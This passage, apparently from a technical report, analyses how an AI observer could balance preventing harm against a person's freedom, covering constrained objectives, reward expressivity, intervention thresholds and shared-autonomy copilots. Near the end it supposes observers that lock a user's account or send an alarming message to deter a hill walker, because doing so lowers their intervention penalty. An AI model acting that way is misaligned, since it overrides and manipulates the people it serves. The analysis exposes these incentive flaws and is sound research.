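| Slack | Minimizes $H$ while keeping $F$ within $\delta$ of its best value | The allowed loss $\delta$ |

### The weighted sum

The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of freedom the designer would give up to prevent one certain harm. Never intervening scores higher than intervening at the edge when $1.0 - 0.20\lambda > 0.8 - 0.05\lambda$, or $\lambda < 1.33$. Intervening at the edge scores higher than escorting until $\lambda$ reaches 12.5. The designer could therefore raise $\lambda$ from 2 to 12 without changing the policy, then take away most of the actor's freedom by raising it to 13.

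Adding several rewards with fixed weights is attractive mainly because it is convenient. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the sum is an ordinary reward function, so every standard training method still works.

The drawback is that $\lambda$ sets an exchange rate, not a level of harm. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a task in which a neural network had to do without at least half of its parameters. Finding a weight that gave roughly that result took seven training runs, while a method that worked with the limit directly took one. They also argue that an explicit limit makes accountability easier, because anyone can check a promise that at most 2% of actors will come to harm and see when it changes. Lowering $\lambda$ also relaxes the protection, but it can pass for routine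 tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. A designer who is willing to trade harm for freedom at a fixed rate should use a weighted sum.

### A limit on harm

Now suppose the designer sets a limit of 0.02 on the chance of harm. Escorting is the only one of the three policies that meets it, and it gives a freedom of 0.3. But the observer can do better by drawing lots. If it intervenes at the edge on 25% of trips and escorts on the other 75%, then

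$$H = 0.25(0.05) + 0.75(0.01) = 0.02, \qquad F = 0.25(0.8) + 0.75(0.3) = 0.425.$$

A lottery between never intervening and escorting could also meet the limit, but would give a freedom of only 0.34.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) shows that such gains from random choice are a general feature of problems with a limit on risk. According to *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the observer only has to pick a policy at random once, at the start, from a set with at most one more policy than there are limits. With one limit, the observer needs at most two policies.

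No value of $\lambda$ makes this lottery the only best policy. At $\lambda = 12.5$, intervening at the edge, escorting and every mixture of the two all score 0.175. At any other value, one of the original policies scores strictly higher than the lottery. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the right weight solves the constrained problem. An ordinary reward always has a best policy without randomness, but the best policy for some constrained problems has to be random.

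The weighted sum can still fail if lotteries are banned. Suppose the observer has a fourth policy, warning actors first and escorting those who carry on, with a harm of 0.02 and a freedom of 0.40. This is the best way to meet the limit without a lottery, but no weight selects it. It scores only 0.15 at $\lambda = 12.5$, while intervening at the edge beats it at lower weights and escorting beats it at higher ones. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a small continuous problem, where every weight selects a policy that either breaks the limit or is stricter than the limit requires. In general, a weighted sum can select only policies that no mixture of other policies beats.

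A different kind of penalty does work. The designer can charge only for harm above the limit:

$$F - \mu \max(0,\; H - 0.02).$$

For any $\mu$ above 12.5, the 25–75 lottery is the unique best choice. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the general condition that the penalty must be steeper than the rate at which relaxing the limit would improve the objective. However, $H$ here is the chance of harm under the whole policy, which cannot be determined from a single state and action, so the formula is a sensible objective but not a reward function $R(s,a)$.

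### Is it acceptable to draw lots over people?

The lottery gives a quarter of trips a 5% risk and the rest a 1% risk, so everyone faces the same 2% risk before the draw. Whether the observer keeps to its limit therefore depends on whether someone checks before or after the draw.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies limits that must hold at every later point as well as at the start, and proves that the best policy then needs no randomness. In the example, if the lottery assigns an actor to the edge policy, the actor faces a 5% risk from then on, which breaks the limit. The observer must therefore escort the actor, or warn first if it can. Compared with the lottery, escorting reduces the actor's freedom by 0.125, and warning first reduces it by 0.025.

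The lottery gives everyone the same odds and more expected freedom than constant escorting, without exceeding the agreed average risk. But if someone gets hurt on an unescorted trip, the only explanation anyone can give them is that the draw went that way. People who are escorted on three trips out of four may also stop looking out for pits, which would raise the risk on unescorted trips above 5% and make the calculation wrong.

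A new draw for every trip is easier to defend than a permanent division of people into two groups, because frequent travelers are all treated about the same over many trips. It would usually be better still to escort people on the trips that look most dangerous instead of using a draw. The observer would then have a reason for treating two people differently, and might also prevent more harm.

### Putting one goal first

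A designer who dislikes both weights and lotteries could give safety strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out which preferences lead to this. Its "Safety First" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. These preferences require a reward with two parts. The observer compares policies by their probability of safety and uses the second part only to break ties.

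In the example, this observer always escorts. It would also give up all the actor's remaining freedom to cut the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.009. On the grid, an observer that sometimes misses a step would hold the actor at W1 forever. Freedom is formally part of the objective, but it would hardly ever affect what the observer does because exact ties are rare.

Strict priority has technical advantages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority there is always a non-random policy that is best from every starting state, whereas under a constraint the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. They acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that cannot be traded off, and such goals may be less common in practice.

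Slack makes the ranking less extreme. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) developed it for machines with a task of their own, such as a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The robot calculates how well it could do the task if it ignored the rug. It then picks the least damaging policy within $\delta$ of that performance.

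For an observer, the actor's freedom can replace the task. Without lotteries, the observer never intervenes if the slack is below 0.2, intervenes at the edge if it is from 0.2 up to 0.7, and escorts the actor if it is 0.7 or more. This reverses the guarantee of a safety constraint, because the actor is sure to keep a certain amount of freedom and gets whatever safety is possible within that.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), an expanded version of the work, includes a way to calculate the slack, $\delta$. The agent solves its task twice, once normally and once with all harmful actions removed, and the difference in expected reward is the least slack that avoids all harm. In simulated box-pushing and driving, damage tended to fall as the researchers increased the slack towards this value, while the agent's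 reward for the task fell only slightly. If the agent cannot do its task without some harm, the calculation gives no finite answer and a person has to choose $\delta$.

Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it would suit an observer that guards against junk mail better than one that guards a pit. They also point out that the agent will use all its slack even for a tiny improvement. In the example, raising $\delta$ from 0.69 to 0.70 reduces the actor's freedom by 0.5 but lowers the chance of harm by only 0.04.

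The methods are closely related. If safety comes first with a slack of 0.01, the observer may accept any chance of harm up to 0.02, which is the same constraint as before. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites an earlier result that constrained problems can be turned into a sequence of priority problems with slack. The ranking can also vary by place, as in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025). An observer could then put safety first beside the pit and freedom first everywhere else.

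### What a single reward cannot rank

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the problem in the three-policy example is general. They consider an agent with several rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, so each policy has an expected total for each reward. An objective is any rule that ranks all policies using those totals. They ask when a single reward $R(s,a)$ would rank all policies in the same order as a given objective.

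Their first theorem says that if such a reward exists, then a weighted sum with fixed weights also does the job:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

So an ordinary reward can produce only rankings that some weighted sum also produces. It therefore can't express constraints or strict priority, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. It generally can't express the product of the two totals either.

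In the example, a limit of 0.02 ranks the edge policy below escorting because the edge policy breaks the limit. It ranks the 25–75 lottery between the two above escorting because the lottery meets the limit and offers more freedom. No reward function can give this order, since the lottery's expected reward is an average of the two policies' expected rewards, and an average can't be higher than both.

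A similar argument works for strict priority, using an added policy that escorts people by a duller route, with the same harm of 0.01 and a freedom of 0.2. Strict priority ranks the dull route below ordinary escorting but above any lottery that mixes ordinary escorting with even a tiny share of the edge policy, since the lottery is slightly riskier. Under an ordinary reward, the lottery's score approaches that of ordinary escorting as the share shrinks, so at some point it must overtake the dull route, which contradicts the strict-priority ranking.

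A single reward function can also fail to express a requirement that the observer act consistently. Suppose the observer should block the actor at both of two junctions or at neither, and a block at one does not affect how often the actor reaches the other. The scores for "both" and "neither" then add up to the same total as the scores for "only the first" and "only the second". If both consistent policies are optimal, the inconsistent ones must be optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses an example with this structure.

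Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about attitudes to risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all possible sequences of events in the same order, then the total of one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total of the other. A designer may feel that the fiftieth interruption is far worse than the first, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this unless the state includes a count of past interruptions.

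How much this matters depends on whether a designer *should* want the rankings that rewards can't express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a proof that a reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns time. Under the classical axiom of independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, should not change which one is better. Constraints violate independence, and both constraints and strict priority violate continuity, the classical axiom that rules out infinitely bad outcomes.

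A defender of the weighted sum could therefore reply that the excluded rankings are unreasonable. The limit in the example makes the observer give up a great deal of freedom to cut the chance of harm from 0.021 to 0.020, but none to cut it from 0.020 to 0.001. This is a strange way to treat harm, though it makes much more sense if the limit is a promise or a legal requirement, because people can check whether the observer has kept to it.

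### What the actor could have done

The theorem that matters most for freedom is about what Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, which concern what could happen rather than what does. Their example is telling an agent that it should always be *able* to return to its starting state, even if it never does. They represent such tasks with a reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$ that also depends on $\tau$, the rule that gives the probability of each next state.

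In any one environment, some ordinary reward provably ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on $\tau$ makes no real difference.

Several measures of freedom are modal, meaning that they depend on what could happen. An ordinary reward can count the refusals an actor meets, because those are events. It is harder to write one that captures the number of safe routes still open, or the chance that the actor would reach W3 if they tried. On the grid, a designer could work out by hand that there are three safe shortest routes from X1 and only one from W2, and reward the observer accordingly. If the pit were at Y1 instead of Y3, there would be four from W2, and the reward would be wrong until someone recalculated it.

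A further difficulty is that whether a square is open to the actor depends on what the observer would do if the actor tried to enter it. If no actor ever tries to enter X3, an observer that would refuse the step and one that would allow it produce the same events, so they earn the same reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* points out that, in general, an ordinary reward can't separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits. So a reward for events can't penalize an observer for closing squares that nobody tries to enter, even though counting those squares was supposed to remove the incentive to discourage people from wanting them. One remedy would be to train the observer with simulated actors who try everything, so that each closed square eventually lowers its reward.

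Skalse and Abate also sketch a method for learning modal tasks. While learning its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do various side tasks from each state, and its reward depends on these estimates. For example, it might get no reward for entering a state from which it can't get back to the start. They leave building and testing the method to future work.

An observer would need to estimate the actor's abilities rather than its own, because Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for its own future abilities can gain by interfering with what others do. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues extended this kind of reward to the agent's effects on others and tested the idea in small grid worlds.

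Alternatively, the designer can use a constraint to specify what must remain possible. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents an algorithm that maximizes an ordinary reward among policies that satisfy a statement in a formal logic of probabilities. Such a statement can specify which states must remain reachable and how likely reaching them must be. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a policy that is the best among similar ones, but not necessarily the best overall.

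### Ways around the theorems

In a single known environment, an ordinary reward is often good enough. Any $\lambda$ above 12.5 makes the observer choose escorting, just as strict priority would. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general construction, which adds information to the state and makes the penalty for a violation larger than everything else the agent could earn. The resulting reward ranks individual runs exactly as a priority order with thresholds would, but it ranks gambles differently. With a penalty of 1,000 for harm, an observer would still accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of harm to gain 0.2 of freedom.

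*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that context-dependent weights can also be built into the state. An observer's reward could then give freedom more weight on a quiet street than on a cliff path. Skalse and Abate object that rewards made for one environment take a lot of work and detailed knowledge, and may stop working when the environment changes.

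Skalse and Abate note that any policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. One such reward gives 0 for doing what the policy prescribes and −1 for anything else. This works even for the policy of warning first, which no $\lambda$ selects, but no ordinary reward makes a randomized policy the only optimal one. The designer must also already know which policy is best. And the reward works poorly for an observer that makes mistakes, because failing to stop someone at the pit loses 1 point, the same as a needless refusal on the other side of the grid. Since trained agents are rarely optimal, Skalse and Abate think a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

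Designers can also use algorithms that do not need a single fixed reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that give one objective strict priority over another, and proves that they converge to the right policies. For constraints, a common approach is to adjust the constraint's weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is below the limit.

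This approach can be unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. An observer trained this way could swing between intervening at the edge and escorting, and its final behavior would depend on when training stopped. Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, corrects each update using the previous one, and they prove that an idealized version settles on a solution.

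### Aiming for enough

All of these methods maximize some quantity, which is risky if the quantity is a poor measure of what matters. For example, an observer that maximizes the number of open squares will work hard to keep even a worthless one open. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed agents that aim for a target range instead. Usually only a few policies maximize a score but many reach an acceptable level, so the agent can choose a safer one from among them.

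At each step, the agent picks one action that would leave it at or below the middle of its range and another that would leave it at or above the middle. It chooses between them at random, with odds that keep the expected total within the range. This works if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. Abel and Ho mention related work from 2025 on agents that keep a total within a given range.

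Suppose the observer's target for freedom is between 0.4 and 0.6. The safest way to meet it is to intervene at the edge on 20% of trips and escort on the rest, which gives a freedom of 0.4 and a 0.018 chance of harm. But an observer that always picks the safest option is maximizing again, which amounts to using the slack method with a different starting point. The proposal's supporters suggest that the observer should favor options with better safety scores without always picking the safest, since those scores may be flawed too.

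They found such flaws in a toy problem of their own, in which an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. They tried two simple scores that were meant to discourage extreme actions but didn't take later steps into account. With one, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days, and with the other, it put off the work until it had to pick six on each of the last two.

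Targets can also restrict the actor more than safety requires. If a freedom level of 0.6 already meets the target, the observer has no reason to raise it to 0.8, even if doing so would add no risk.

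## When is an intervention worth its cost?

Even an observer with a settled objective has to decide, each time the actor presents an action, whether to interfere with that particular one. Suppose an intervention costs $c$ in annoyance and lost freedom, and always prevents the harm. Without it, a harm that costs $H$ occurs with probability $p$. Letting the action pass costs $pH$ on average, so the observer should intervene when

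$$p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

With $c = 5$ and $H = 100$, the threshold is 5%. The ratio $H/c$ is the number of interruptions that together are as bad as one harm, in this case 20. It works much like the weight $\lambda$ in a weighted sum.

With a threshold this low, most interventions are unnecessary. If the risk is 6% each time, 94 of every 100 interventions stop a harmless action. The observer is still right to intervene, because the 100 interruptions reduce the reward by 500, while the six harms they prevent would have reduced it by 600.

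If an intervention doesn't always work, only the harm it prevents counts as its benefit. An intervention that prevents half the harms has a threshold of 10%.

### Acting, asking and staying silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a more general rule for software that offers help. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and could bring up the calendar or fill in an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help.

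Let $K$ be what the user loses if the program acts when the user doesn't want help, and $B$ what the user gains if it acts when the user does. The program should act when

$$p > \frac{K}{K+B}.$$

The simple rule is the special case where a needless intervention loses $K = 5$ and a needed one gains $B = 100 - 5 = 95$, which again gives a threshold of 5%.

However, Horvitz's $p$ is the chance that the user *wants* the service, while the observer's $p$ is the chance of harm. The two differ when people know the risk and accept it. Suppose 6% of the clicks on one kind of link lead to a fraudulent page, but a third of those clicks come from people who know the page is fake and want to look at it. The chance that an intervention is both needed and wanted is then 4%, below the threshold.

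Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless action, but asking is less useful than acting promptly when the user does want help. The program should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is low, ask when it is moderate, and act when it is high.

An observer's equivalent of a question is a warning. Suppose a warning costs 1 and 60% of people heed it, while a block costs 5 and always works:

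| Observer's choice | Expected cost | Cheapest when the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Let the action pass | $100p$ | below 1.7% |
| Warn | $1 + 40p$ | 1.7% to 10% |
| Block | $5$ | above 10% |

If an observer can warn as well as block, the threshold for blocking rises from 5% to 10%. An observer that can only block would therefore take the choice away from many people for whom a warning would have been better.

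Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that missing help matters more when the user is in a hurry. Hui and Boutilier (2006) built this idea into a help system for text editing, designed with mildly impaired users in mind. The system infers the user's type and current state, then computes the expected utility of each kind of help and of no help. LookOut also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Letting the actor set these values seems a good default for an observer, since the actor knows best how annoying an interruption is, though an actor who doesn't know about the danger may set the penalty for interrupting too high.

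### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold rule treats the decision as now or never, but an observer can often wait and see. Suppose that one step later it will know for certain whether harm is coming, but that with probability $m$ it will by then be too late to prevent it. Waiting has an expected cost of

$$p\,[(1-m)\,c + m H].$$

At a risk of 6%, waiting is better than intervening now unless the chance of being too late exceeds 82%. A 6% risk is so close to the threshold that intervening now is barely better than doing nothing, so there is little to lose by waiting. At a risk of 50%, the observer should wait only if the chance of being too late is below about 5%.

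On the grid, half of the shortest routes from X1 go through the pit. If an observer waits for the step into Y3 and misses it one time in a hundred, its expected cost is about 3, compared with 5 for stopping the actor at X1. This favors the late rule, although an actor who goes through X3 must also walk two extra squares.

Horvitz had a different reason for waiting: an interruption may be less annoying later. He measured how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. A phishing warning might appear after the reader has finished the message and clicked the link, when the evidence is better and an interruption may be less annoying, but before the reader types the password.

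### Warnings that people stop heeding

In the table above, the observer warns only people whose risk is below 10%, so at least nine warnings in ten are false alarms. Weerawardhana and colleagues worried that people would turn such an observer off. People may instead leave it on but start to ignore its warnings, which hospital staff call *alarm fatigue*.

Overusing warnings would affect freedom as well as safety. If only 20% of people heed warnings, a warning costs $1 + 80p$, which is never less than the cheaper of the other two options. The observer should then stay silent when the risk is below 5% and block when it is above. An observer that warns so often that people stop listening will therefore end up blocking people it could once have warned.

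The penalty for a warning should include the harm that results when the actor heeds later warnings less. Suppose each false alarm makes the actor 0.1 percentage points less likely to heed each of the next 100 warnings, and each of those warnings is given when there is a 5% risk of a harm of size 100. Each later warning then prevents $0.001 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.005$ less harm on average, which adds up to 0.5 over the 100 warnings. This raises the penalty from 1 to about 1.5, and the threshold for warning from 1.7% to 2.5%.

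An observer that weighs each warning separately will not account for this harm. A trained observer could learn to, but only from real or simulated people who tire of false alarms. The design of the warning can also help. LookOut, for example, withdrew its question after a delay if the user ignored it, and did so sooner when the user seemed less likely to want help.

### How trained systems set the price

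Nobody can write down $p$ for every moment of a flight or a drive, so trained systems usually use a learned value, $Q(s,a)$, instead. It estimates the total reward expected after action $a$ in state $s$. The observer's expected gain from overriding the actor is the value of the observer's action minus the value of the actor's.

Much of this work concerns *shared autonomy*, in which a person (the pilot) and a machine (the copilot) control one system together. Researchers often test their methods on Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at a marked site.

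An influential early method did not charge for interventions at all. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the copilot discard every action that was much worse than the best one, then take whichever remaining action was closest to the pilot's. An action $a$ survives if

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}),$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst actions available. If $\alpha$ is 0, the copilot always takes the best action, and if $\alpha$ is 1, the pilot always gets their way. The researchers wanted to stay close to the pilot's action partly because people steer by watching the effects of what they do. A machine that keeps ignoring their input makes that input worse.

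Twelve people played 30 rounds of Lunar Lander alone and 30 with the copilot, with $\alpha$ set to 0.6. The copilot could not see the landing site and had to infer it from the pilot's commands. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Each human-copilot pair succeeded more often than the copilot on its own, but crashed more often. Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

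Reddy and colleagues also had four people land a real quadrotor drone with its camera pointing at a chosen object. With the copilot, they again succeeded more often and crashed less. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the person gave a command and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot never overrode anyone. People turned the camera towards the object, then let go of the controls and left the landing to the copilot. This is good evidence for dividing the work between person and copilot, but we can't learn from it when a copilot should override.

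Because the tolerance $\alpha$ is a share of the gap between the best and worst actions, the copilot can correct trivial mistakes in safe situations while allowing serious ones in dangerous situations. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and a gap of 1 point, it overrides an action that is 0.7 points worse than the best. With a gap of 100 points, it accepts an action that is 50 points worse.

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, put an explicit price on interventions. Their soft version subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward at every time step in which the copilot's action differs from the pilot's:

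$$\bar{R} = R - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[a^{\text{copilot}} \neq a^{\text{pilot}}].$$

This is a form of the threshold rule that a machine can learn. If the penalty for a crash is 100 and $\lambda$ is 5, a single override is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of a crash by more than 5 percentage points.

Their hard version limits how many times the copilot can override the pilot in each episode and includes the number of overrides left in the state. Once none are left, the pilot's actions always go through. The limit gives the copilot a reason to hold back even when an override would do some good. Suppose it has one override left, the current action carries a 20% risk of a harm scored at 100, and there is an even chance that a later action will carry a 60% risk of the same harm. Using the override now prevents an expected harm of 20, while saving it prevents 30, so the copilot should let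 the current action pass. If each override instead carried a penalty of 5, with no limit, the copilot would stop both actions.

Choosing $\lambda$ by hand is difficult because the right value depends on the scale of the other rewards. Tan and colleagues therefore let the user choose a target rate of overrides, $k$, and adjust $\lambda$ after every step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(I - k)\big),$$

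where $I$ is 1 if the copilot has just overridden the pilot and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is a small step size. With $k = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, each override raises the price by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. The price therefore holds steady when the copilot overrides one step in ten.

They tested all three versions on Lunar Lander and the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, using only simulated pilots, such as an expert that sometimes repeats its last action or presses a random key. The fixed penalty did best, usually needing the fewest overrides to reach a given score. On *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of steps. The budget worked very badly for the pilot that repeated its actions, because that pilot took much longer to finish and the budget ran out.

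The self-adjusting penalty is the most appealing version for a user, since a target of 0.1 is supposed to mean "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". In practice, the copilot tended to override often, whatever the target. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't work for users who want very few interventions, the ones who care most about freedom.

### Intervening without knowing the goal

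McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that Tan and colleagues penalize all interventions equally, when only unnecessary ones should be penalized. The distinction makes little difference in the simple threshold rule. If the penalty of 5 applies only to unnecessary interventions, the threshold falls from $5/100$ (5%) to $5/105$ (about 4.8%), because nearly all interventions near the threshold are unnecessary. The distinction matters more under a hard budget, where a justified early override can leave the actor unprotected later.

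Interventional assist doesn't penalize interventions. The copilot isn't told which landing site the pilot wants, so it compares its own action with the pilot's under every possible goal. It overrides the pilot only if its own action is better for all of them. Steering a car into a wall is a mistake wherever the driver is going, so the copilot would correct it. It would allow a left turn that suits only one of ten possible destinations.

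To compare the two actions, the researchers first train an expert that can see the goal, then score both with its learned values. They prove that the method doesn't make a near-perfect pilot worse, and that with a very poor pilot it does at least as well as the copilot. For pilots in between, their bounds allow some loss in performance.

Eight people with no experience of the game each played 90 rounds of Lunar Lander in each of three conditions, without being told which was which:

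| Condition | Landed at the site | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Interventional assist | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Participants found the game easier and felt more in control with interventional assist than with the constantly active copilot. They also thought their inputs affected the craft more, about as much as when they flew alone. With simulated pilots, interventional assist beat Tan and colleagues' penalty. A pilot that often acted at random landed successfully 83% of the time with interventional assist and 58% with the penalty.

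This is the best evidence here that an observer can leave people more freedom and also help them more. But interventional assist led to more than twice as many crashes as the constantly active copilot. If a successful landing scores 1, a crash scores $-K$ and nothing else counts, interventional assist is better only when $K$ is below about 5. A $K$ that low is reasonable for a game, but with a real spacecraft the constantly active copilot would probably be better.

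The rule also depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is. A tiny improvement justifies an override if it holds for every goal, but a single goal that favors a dangerous action prevents an override, however unlikely that goal is. McMahan and colleagues suggest that future versions could give likely goals more weight or leave out unlikely ones, though either change would bring back a threshold that somebody has to choose.

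### When the actor is a machine that learns

In two related designs, the actor is a software agent that is still learning its task, and the observer intervenes to keep it safe. Neither design involves people, but both specify who incurs the penalty for an intervention.

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, divide the work between two agents. The Task Agent pursues the ordinary reward. The Safety Agent sees each action that the Task Agent proposes and can replace it, and tries to maximize

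$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-L_t - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{intervenes at } t]\big)\right],$$

where $L_t$ is the cost of any safety violation at step $t$. In their analysis, the Safety Agent steps in when its value from acting now, after paying $c$, is at least as high as its value from letting the action pass. This extends the threshold rule to a whole sequence of decisions, so it takes account of the chance to intervene later.

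The Safety Agent's objective doesn't include the task. Only the fixed cost $c$ of intervening stops it from taking over completely, so the actor's freedom depends entirely on $c$. In one test, the Task Agent had to cross a network of one-way paths, and the shortest route ran through a zone where each node had a 50% chance of imposing a penalty of 100. Avoiding one such node prevented an average loss of 50, so a Safety Agent that could do it with one intervention should have been willing to intervene for any $c$ up to 50.

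DESTA learned the shortest safe route faster than the six standard methods it was compared with. It also had fewer safety violations than the other methods in Lunar Lander and in Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares. Adding a Safety Agent to an agent that had already learned an unsafe policy made that agent safe, and it still completed its task.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the proposed action with a cautious fallback, such as braking. If $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the estimated probability of ending up in an unsafe state after action $a$, and $\mu$ is the fallback policy, the observer overrides the action when

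$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

The rule therefore depends on how much risk the override would remove, not on the total risk. Suppose a car is already skidding, with a 30% chance of a crash if it brakes and 32% if it does what the actor wants. With $\eta$ at 5%, the observer lets the action pass because braking would reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points. Under a rule that blocked every action with a risk above 5%, the observer would take control for almost no benefit.

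Wagener and colleagues also prove that their rule always leaves the actor at least one permitted action, if the fallback uses only actions the actor could also take. An observer that followed this rule could not refuse both moves out of W1 unless standing still counted as an action.

Here the penalty for an intervention goes to the actor instead of the observer. As far as the actor can tell, an intervention ends the episode with a penalty of 1, however long the fallback stays in control. The actor therefore learns to avoid interventions, and the researchers can eventually remove the observer. In simulations of a small robot and a running "half-cheetah", this approach led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard methods.

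With the half-cheetah, one simple override rule prevented every violation during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the observer. They suspect that in some situations the rule rejected every action the learner could try, so the learner never found out what would have been acceptable.

They also bound the learner's loss. If $P$ is the probability that the best policy would trigger an override, the learner may fall short of that policy by up to $2P$ times the highest possible total reward, plus any error from imperfect training. With $P$ at 10%, the loss is up to 20% of the highest possible total reward, plus that error. The learner loses reward because it avoids anything the observer would stop, including things worth doing.

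### What a count of interventions misses

A fixed penalty per intervention gives an observer an incentive to make each one do as much as possible. Suppose the observer expects to warn an email user ten times during the day, at a penalty of 1 point per warning. Locking the account in the morning counts as one intervention, so it saves 9 points. A hard budget encourages the same behavior, since the lockout leaves more interventions for other days.

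In DESTA's Frozen Lake experiment, two routes led to the goal with the same reward, but one was dangerous. The Safety Agent learned to redirect the Task Agent at the first step. This is harmless and efficient when the actor has no preference between the routes, but a person might have had a reason to start down the dangerous one.

Penalizing the duration of an intervention handles the simplest cases. Tan and colleagues apply a penalty of $\lambda$ for every time step in which the copilot overrides the pilot. Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so a one-second takeover incurs a penalty of $50\lambda$. But the penalty is the same whether the copilot makes a small correction or does the opposite of what the pilot wants. Penalizing severity as well would distinguish these cases.

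One way to combine the two is to multiply the share of functions an intervention blocks by how long it lasts. A lockout that disables 80% of a mail program for an hour then counts as 48 minutes of lost use. Ten warnings that each cover the whole screen for six seconds count as one minute. The lockout now counts 48 times as much as the warnings instead of a tenth as much.

The exact penalty formula still affects which intervention the observer chooses. If the penalty depends only on duration, it is smaller for slamming on the brakes for one second than for slowing the car gently for ten. If it depends on the size of the correction times its duration, ten one-second corrections of size 1 carry the same total penalty as one of size 10. Squaring the size makes the penalty for the single large correction ten times as high, which favors gentle and early intervention. None of these formulas accounts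 for how much a particular option matters to the actor. Disabling the Send button, for example, blocks only one function, but it may be the only one the user needs that day.

The penalty also has to apply for as long as the button stays disabled, even if the user stops trying to press it. In the same way, a closed square on the grid should count toward the penalty whether or not the actor tries to enter it.

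The observer's incentive to discourage what the actor wants to do is harder to remove. A hill walker who goes out 50 days a year might need an average of 0.4 interventions per outing, each with a penalty of 5, so the observer expects a total penalty of 100 over the year. If a single alarming message, also with a penalty of 5, would put the walker off for good, sending it reduces the expected total by 95. Adding penalties for severity or duration doesn't help, because a walker who stays at home never needs an intervention.

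Including the value of the walks does help. If each outing is worth 3 points, going out all year yields $150 - 100 = 50$, while the alarming message yields −5, so the observer has no reason to send it. But if the designer values each outing at 1 point, the message scores higher again. The walker's freedom therefore depends on the designer's estimate of how much walking is worth.

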